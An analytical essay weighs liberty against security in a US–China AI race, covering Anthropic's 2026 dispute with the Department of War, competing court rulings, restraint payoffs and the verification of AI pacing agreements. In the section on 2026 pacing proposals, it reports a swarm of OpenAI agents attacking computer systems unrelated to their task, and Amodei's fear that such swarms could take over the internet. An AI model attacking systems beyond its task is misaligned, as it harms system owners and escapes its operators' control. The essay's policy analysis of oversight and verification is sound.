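Law already treats a few rights as absolute. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend many rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but never the bans on torture and slavery. Most AI security measures affect privacy, speech and association, which governments may restrict even in normal times. A judge can authorise a wiretap, for example. So it is hard to sustain an absolute objection to surveillance itself, though such an objection would apply if officials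 tortured a suspected spy.

A better argument for refusing to trade away free elections and independent courts is that they let a country correct its mistakes, and this holds even if rights aren't absolute. Every number in the calculation could be wrong. If officials overestimate the danger and read too many messages, voters can replace them and judges can stop the searches. If officials suspend elections or ignore judges, nobody may be able to correct the error, and *r* falls towards zero. Ignatieff likewise thinks an emergency should never let a president stay in office longer, suspend elections or change the constitution.

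### Leaders who judge their own emergencies

Another objection is that the people who decide whether an emergency exists often gain from declaring one. A president gets more power by overstating either the threat or how much the measures would help, and voters can't easily check either claim when the evidence is secret. Ignatieff compares such leaders to Medea, who in Euripides' play kills her children and says she is sparing them a worse death at the hands of strangers. He writes that people who answer to nobody but themselves can pass off any act as a lesser evil.

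In the 1920s the German jurist Carl Schmitt defended the opposite view, that a state under attack needs a ruler who can decide when the normal rules no longer apply. He presented this as a way to save the Weimar Republic from its enemies, but he later became an apologist for Hitler. Many Germans made a similar choice in 1933, Ignatieff notes, because they thought dictatorship a lesser evil than communism or civil war, a judgment that proved disastrously wrong.

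Outside review can catch such mistakes. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Jackson agreed and suggested that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But review fails if the government controls the evidence. When the Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944, government lawyers had not told it about a naval intelligence report that found only a small number of them dangerous.

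Ronald Steel (2004), reviewing *The Lesser Evil* in the New York Times, accused Ignatieff of telling readers how to do terrible things for a good cause and feel good about it. That is unfair, since Ignatieff wants officials to feel guilty, but his own record shows how hard it is to judge which evil is lesser. He supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American and British governments justified with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist, and in 2007 he wrote that he had been wrong. An estimate of how close China is to superintelligence would rest on similar intelligence reports.

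This problem is a reason to discount claims of necessity from people who would gain power or money from them, including companies that want government contracts. Refusing to weigh the dangers wouldn't solve it, since a leader who ignores a real threat is also making a judgement.

### Whose liberty pays

People who talk about trading liberty for security often mean other people's liberty. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Ignatieff cites, described the choice after the September 11 attacks as one between "our" security and "their" freedom, especially the freedom of Muslim men and immigrants. The US government detained nearly 5,000 foreigners, and by the time Ignatieff wrote, it had charged none of them with terrorism.

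This problem doesn't show up in the model because *d* is a single number for the whole country. Suppose a measure takes away all the freedom of 2% of the population and leaves everyone else untouched. The average is 0.98, so the measure passes easily if it raises the chance of winning from 60% to 80%. With the same odds, a measure that took away a third of every citizen's freedom would fail when defeat is worth 0, although many people would consider the first measure much more unjust.

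The judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, argued that the government was right to intern Japanese Americans as a precaution, because nobody knew at the time whether it would shorten the war. Ignatieff replies that the harm to more than 100,000 people was certain and severe, while the benefit was very doubtful. Congress apologised and paid $20,000 to each survivor in 1988, more than 40 years later.

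Researchers and engineers of Chinese descent are the people most likely to suffer in an AI race with China, as they did under the China Initiative. Treating them as suspects could also make the United States less likely to win, if talented people left or stayed away. A fairer policy would apply the same checks to everyone with access to the same secrets and compensate people the government wrongly excludes.

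Defeat would also harm some people more than others. A temporary Chinese lead might barely affect most Americans, but it could end self-government in Taiwan, whose people have no vote on American security measures. An American who refuses every intrusion on her own privacy might be leaving someone in Taipei to bear the risk, and any comparison that counts only Americans omits that risk.

### If the democracy was already eroding

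All of these numbers start from an intact democracy, worth 1. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, but only "assuming the US maintains this character", meaning its liberal and democratic character. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered the country's score from 94 out of 100 for 2010 to 83 for 2020. China's score for 2020 was still far below that, at 9.

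Erosion lowers the threshold for justifying security measures, because less remains to lose, but it also makes the measures less likely to be reversed, because courts are weaker and officials are used to ignoring them. If an American victory without the measures were worth only 0.8, and defeat 0, then *d* would have to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.75. Suppose a healthy democracy has a 70% chance of reversing the measures. Its damaged victory is worth 0.79 on average, which is above its threshold of 0.75. If an eroding democracy has only a 40% chance, and can recover no more than its earlier 0.8, its damaged victory is worth 0.5 on average, which is below its threshold of 0.6.

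Democratic erosion also weakens the moral case for allowing exceptions. Ignatieff relies on legislators, judges and reporters to keep a lesser evil from growing into a greater one, and he admits that a democracy with deferential judges and a government that resists scrutiny probably won't strike the right balance. If the allegations in the lawsuits over surveillance of peaceful ICE critics are true, officials have already used surveillance in ways a security programme is supposed to rule out.

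An eroding democracy may still face a real rival. It can still guard its model weights and keep its chip controls, since these measures give officials little power over voters. Giving such a government powers to search citizens' data or command AI companies is more dangerous. Even people who trust the present government have reason for caution, because its successor will inherit any powers it is given.

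## Attempts to limit which measures a democracy may use

A country can keep dangerous powers from its present government and the next by ruling them out in advance. On this view, a democracy can compete hard with China and still refuse certain means, even when officials think they would help. Dario Amodei proposed the best-known rule of this kind in January 2026. Within weeks, his company, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the US military over two similar limits.

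### Amodei's rule

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to the four uses of AI that he thinks could most help someone seize or keep power.

He rules out two of them completely, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and calls both "entirely illegitimate". His example of mass propaganda is a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses what it learns to shape all of their opinions.

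He would allow the other two, fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice, with safeguards. Drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's, and a democracy needs good strategy as much as its enemies do. He most fears having too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such systems directly.

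Amodei also hopes democracies could turn their own restraint into an international taboo. He would treat some uses of powerful AI, such as large-scale surveillance, as crimes against humanity.

### Hard cases

A democracy can resemble its adversary to varying degrees, and much of the resemblance is harmless. Every government has spies and secrets, and a democracy that copied China's use of AI in hospitals would not sacrifice its values. The rule works better if "more like" refers only to what makes a government autocratic. We can then ask whether a given use of AI makes the rulers harder to remove or check.

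This version gives clear answers in some cases. American warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and no voter is less free because of them. A swarm of drones that could follow people through an American city would be far more dangerous, even if a person approved every shot, because a few officials could use it against a crowd. In these cases, a weapon's autonomy matters less than where it can operate and how many people it takes to run it.

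Surveillance of foreigners is harder to classify. Amodei would presumably allow Section 702, which targets people overseas, but the FBI has also used it to search for Americans' messages. A few thousand such searches a year may not count as mass surveillance, but an agency with AI could make millions, and there is no obvious number at which they would become mass surveillance.

The narrower version of the rule also misses some propaganda abroad that Amodei might want to forbid. He wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and AI could do some of that work by persuading people. In 2020 and 2021, the US military used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against a Chinese Covid vaccine. The campaign didn't make any American official harder to remove, but it is hard to argue that it didn't make the United States more like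 its adversary.

Strategic advice may be the hardest case, because a model that helps a president deter an invasion of Taiwan could also help him find a pretext for postponing an election. The only safeguards are the model's refusals and oversight by other people who can read the president's requests.

The rule also doesn't restrict secrecy or state direction of companies, because it covers what a government does with AI and not how it gets the AI. A president could follow it in all four uses and still commandeer every AI company in the country. The rule does nothing to slow an arms race either. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks Amodei for this, arguing that a race between "The Good Guys" and the autocrats makes a world war more likely.

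### Two limits in a military contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The military's terms were looser than the public's and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through the software or see what the Department asked Claude to do. The Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

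In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

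The day before its deadline, the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Department wasn't interested in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who sets the limits. If the law is the only limit, the Department's lawyers interpret it, and American law lets agencies buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant. A contract that bans "mass surveillance" might prohibit those purchases even where the law allows them.

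The Department also had more practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI controversies, press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

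On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Amodei's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the label implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

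### The government's response

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Department six months to phase them out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

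The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

Other officials behaved as if Anthropic were no threat. On 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The administration was still divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

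### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress lets only one appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, hear challenges under one of the laws, and the results conflict.

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The Department had first suggested that the company could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memo Michael had counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

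In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the label 2–1.

The law in that case, passed in 2018, is broader. The majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it trains every new version, and the military can't use old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI.

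Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's account of motive is plausible for the military's own systems, since any buyer might drop a supplier that refused its terms, but it can't explain the other measures. To buy a different model, Hegseth did not need to stop defence contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, and Trump did not need to take it away from the Treasury. Those steps look like punishment, and Lin had good evidence for calling them that.

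On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November the court still hadn't decided, though Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Going into December, Lin's ruling had set aside one label, but the other still kept Claude out of the military's systems.

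### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. In a January memo, he required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, so the agreements eight companies signed in May presumably contain it. The full contracts aren't public.

OpenAI has revealed the most about its deal, which it announced within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the deal included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sounded like the terms Anthropic had just lost business over. But the wording OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy. Amodei told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater". After heavy public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a clause against deliberate surveillance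 of Americans, including through purchased data.

If that clause means what it appears to mean, the Department accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it had rejected from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how binding the clause is without seeing the rest of the contract, or whether anyone at OpenAI could detect a breach.

### An unelected company

Trump and Hegseth had a serious argument behind their insults, which was that voters choose the president and Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company with large sales in China refused to let its model help defend Taiwan, many people who admire Anthropic's stand would be appalled, yet that company would be claiming the same right as Anthropic. Amodei himself puts AI companies on his list of those who might misuse AI to take power.

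However, declining to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic gave the military no orders and had no means of stopping an operation. It asked the Department to keep honoring a promise or buy from another company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in May, saying the government could simply not buy the model. This also answers the Taiwan example, since the government could turn to a company willing to help.

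The reply is weaker when there are fewer suppliers. If one company had a model far ahead of the others, its terms would in effect be national policy. The Department was also right to reject any arrangement in which officers had to call a company during an attack, although the two sides could have avoided the need for such calls by agreeing on exceptions beforehand.

A supplier has a stronger case for refusing to help a democracy with mass surveillance than for refusing to help with weapons for use abroad. An elected government gets its authority from elections, and mass surveillance can weaken the opposition and the press that make elections meaningful, so refusing to help with it protects voters' power to choose. That argument is harder to make about the weapons, because voters normally leave it to the military and its overseers to decide whether a drone is reliable enough for battle.

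### Replacing the supplier

A single company's refusal rarely stops a programme. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Other contractors took over and Maven grew. Arranging a replacement for Claude took even less time than replacing Google.

Refusal still has some effects. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Department, which needed months to remove Claude from its systems, and the public learned that officials wanted these limits gone. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic, got its extra clause on surveillance after the dispute had made OpenAI's own terms a public issue, so Anthropic's refusal may have improved that contract.

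The penalties discourage companies from seeking such limits. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next company that wants a limit risks losing far more than one contract.

### When the rival seems to be ahead

Limits are easiest to keep while a country is winning, but Google dropped one in February 2025, when China wasn't ahead. The company had promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The executives who announced the change cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead.

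Under this pressure, Amodei's rule would be easier to keep for domestic mass surveillance than for autonomous weapons. Giving up domestic mass surveillance puts a democracy at little disadvantage in the race, so a Chinese lead wouldn't make that ban much harder to keep. But if Chinese drones could attack without waiting for a person and American ones couldn't, commanders would have a strong case for removing the delay, and Amodei's "extreme care and scrutiny" would be hard to defend to people who were losing a battle.

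Anthropic's stated reason for refusing was also temporary, because it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and models improve every few months. Once they are reliable enough, the remaining objection is that too few people would control them, and testing a drone's accuracy wouldn't resolve that.

### Putting the limits into law

Much of the trouble over who decides would disappear if Congress wrote the limits.

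| Where the limit is written | Whom it covers | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's contract | One supplier | The government, by choosing another supplier |
| A Department directive | The whole Department | The secretary |
| A statute | Every agency and supplier it names | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses |

A statute would address the complaint about unelected executives, and the government couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. It would also be harder to drop in a panic, because repealing a law takes public votes, whereas Hegseth changed the terms of every future AI contract with one memo.

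The existing safeguards on weapons are mostly directives. The Department's policy, last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Department had filled only three of its ten authorised positions for Responsible AI staff, who are meant to uphold such policies, according to a government audit described in Bot Mutiny. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

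In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved such rules that summer. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the senators' efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December.

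A new surveillance law would have to cover what agencies can now do legally, including buying personal data and recording conversations in public places, because a ban on "unlawful" monitoring would add nothing. Amodei supports such a law, and perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

The main difficulty is that legislation can be slow. Amodei complained in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the powerful AI he expects. A majority can also write weak limits, or suspend strong ones when it is frightened. A statute would still need inspectors to detect secret violations.

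Contract limits can cover some of that gap, since a company can write one in a week for a use that no legislator has considered. But companies that set these limits need protection from retaliation. Congress could provide it by amending the 2018 law to state that a supplier who openly refuses a use is not a security risk, which is what Henderson thought the law already meant. The government could still switch suppliers, but it couldn't treat the refusal as sabotage.

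## Whether agreement with the rival removes the dilemma

A democracy that limits its own methods is still racing, and it may drop the limits if it falls behind. An agreement with China not to build superintelligence would remove the need to race, but it can last only if each government expects the other to keep it.

### The payoffs of racing and holding back

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. A promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

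Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead. Each side still races if it expects the other to race. But if it expects the other to hold back, it prefers to do the same, because even a side that races alone risks war, losing control of its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

They illustrate this with a table of payoffs that appears to contain a mistake. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, the table gives it 2 and gives the racing state 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back even when its rival races, since 2 is more than 1, and trust wouldn't matter. The text says the opposite. Swapping the 2 and the 0 makes the table match the text:

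| Payoff to a state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let *t* be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10*t* on average, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*. Holding back is better whenever *t* is above one in nine, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

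That result depends heavily on the chosen payoffs. Let *L* be what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and *G* what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. The state needs *t* to be above *L*/(*L* + *G*). Here *L* is 1 and *G* is 8, but other payoffs are just as easy to defend:

| Change to the corrected payoffs | Minimum *t* for restraint |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9, not 2 | 50% |
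| Holding back alone is worth −20, not 0 | 72% |
| Both changes | 95% |
| Racing alone is worth 11 | Restraint never pays |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect", because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But they also treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, so holding back alone should probably be worth much less than 0, unless a mutual race is nearly as bad.

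The value of racing alone is even harder to agree on. Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Someone who agrees with him and trusts American institutions to survive a victory might prefer winning to mutual restraint, so an agreement would be a prisoner's dilemma for that person. China's payoffs may differ too. Concentrated power is a disaster for a democracy but not necessarily for the ruler of a one-party state, unless he fears someone else will control the AI. Beijing would still have reason to fear war and loss of control.

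### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea in September, alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

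His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train new models. In November he also outlined American legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

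In a September essay, Amodei asked for both China's cooperation and measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's computing power.

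Chip controls give Washington something to trade, but if the controls were permanent, a China that held back would be accepting permanent inferiority. It would then gain less from mutual restraint, so it would need more trust before agreeing. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the controls while the two sides talk.

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But later that month, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The dialogue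 also covers model testing, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that it includes no commitment to slow development.

After that meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military operations. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, and Trump told Asia-Pacific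 leaders that he opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Other countries have gone no further. Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. These steps may help officials get to know each other and avoid accidents, but neither country has promised to hold back, so the steps can't show that either would keep such a promise.

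### Whether China would simply continue

Many critics think an autocracy would sign an agreement and carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It signed the 1972 convention banning them, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet Union behaved differently under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did have inspections. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors stayed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and Washington later accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The two cases suggest that an autocracy's compliance depends partly on what the other side can see, although Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted the missile treaty to work.

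Beijing has reasons to distrust Washington as well. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Even if inspections showed that China was keeping an agreement, they couldn't make the United States keep it too.

Some critics would object to slowing down even if the rival didn't cheat. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, had three billion downloads in six months. Leavy is right that the plan would burden American open-weight developers, because rules that require a company to withdraw a dangerous model are hard to apply when anyone can copy the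 model's files. But a country whose models become less popular abroad than a rival's can win those users back.

His other point depends on who slows down. The United States has an average lead of seven months, so it could wait 90 days once on its own and still be ahead. Three such waits would use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. If both countries took the same three waits, the United States would keep its lead. The objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone and much weaker against a verified joint one.

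### What inspectors would have to see

An inspector has to see enough to know whether a country is cheating, but what she sees may also help her own country attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Neither side trusts the other if inspections reveal too little, but if they reveal too much, a state may prefer an expensive arms race to exposing its weaknesses. The fear can be justified. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

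Katzke and Futerman use related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to ask how bad this problem would be for AI. An agreement is easier when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous, recognisable data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. A state could also keep the project's computers separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of one wouldn't learn about the other.

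This argument was more convincing in 2024, when it was written. Amodei now says that AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason for faster progress. If that continues, a company could approach superintelligence in the same data centres that serve its customers, without starting a separate project. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not whether the models inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model.

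Inspectors could learn more by other means, but at a higher cost to secrecy:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | What a country or company might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where the largest data centres are | Little that a rival can't already see |
| A register of advanced chips | Who has enough chips for a large project | Purchases and total computing power |
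| Records kept by the chips | Whether a large training run broke the rules | Possibly details of models and customers |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | How fast research is moving, and why | The most valuable research secrets |

The third method could work without revealing everything. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. A developer would later have to show inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot, while keeping the model and its data confidential. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. But his system was designed to check training runs, and a limit on automated research would also have to cover what finished models do.

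Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. They may be enough for an agreement among American companies. An agreement with China would require Beijing to trust evaluators at Anthropic and Washington to trust evaluators at DeepSeek, where an employee who reported a violation could go to prison. Neutral inspectors would be more credible, but they would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A ban on very large training runs would be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of research.

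An inspection system would have to detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. If AI could improve greatly within weeks, annual inspections would be too infrequent. Each country might also keep a team ready to restart development at short notice. It would still have to guard its model weights, since a stolen model could give a cheater a head start. An agreement would therefore remove only some of the reasons for security measures.

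### Inspection powers at home

An agreement would bind private companies, so the US government would need legal power to find their chips and enter their data centres. It already has similar power over chemical plants. Under the law that implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors can visit private American plants, but the government needs a warrant if the owner refuses. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and exemptions like this make the other side suspicious.

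Inspections of this sort would intrude much less than the worst measures a race might bring. Frontier training needs so many specialised chips that inspectors could ignore home computers and most businesses. They would not need to read anyone's messages or sort citizens by their politics. Cloud companies are a harder case, because records of how their chips are used could reveal what their customers are doing. The law would have to bar agencies from using those records for anything except checking compliance.

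Inspections would also restrain the government itself. A president who wanted to build a superintelligence in secret would have to hide it from foreign inspectors as well as Congress. Hiding it from both would be easier under a secret national project. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the public would know about the main monitoring powers before they took effect.

The threat to liberty would grow if superintelligence became cheaper to build. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors might then have to monitor universities and small companies, and eventually individual researchers. A treaty could deny inspectors authority below a set number of chips and require a new vote to lower that threshold. But if a few thousand chips were enough to build superintelligence,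 governments would have to choose between leaving many possible projects unchecked and monitoring a large part of the computing industry for as long as the agreement lasted.
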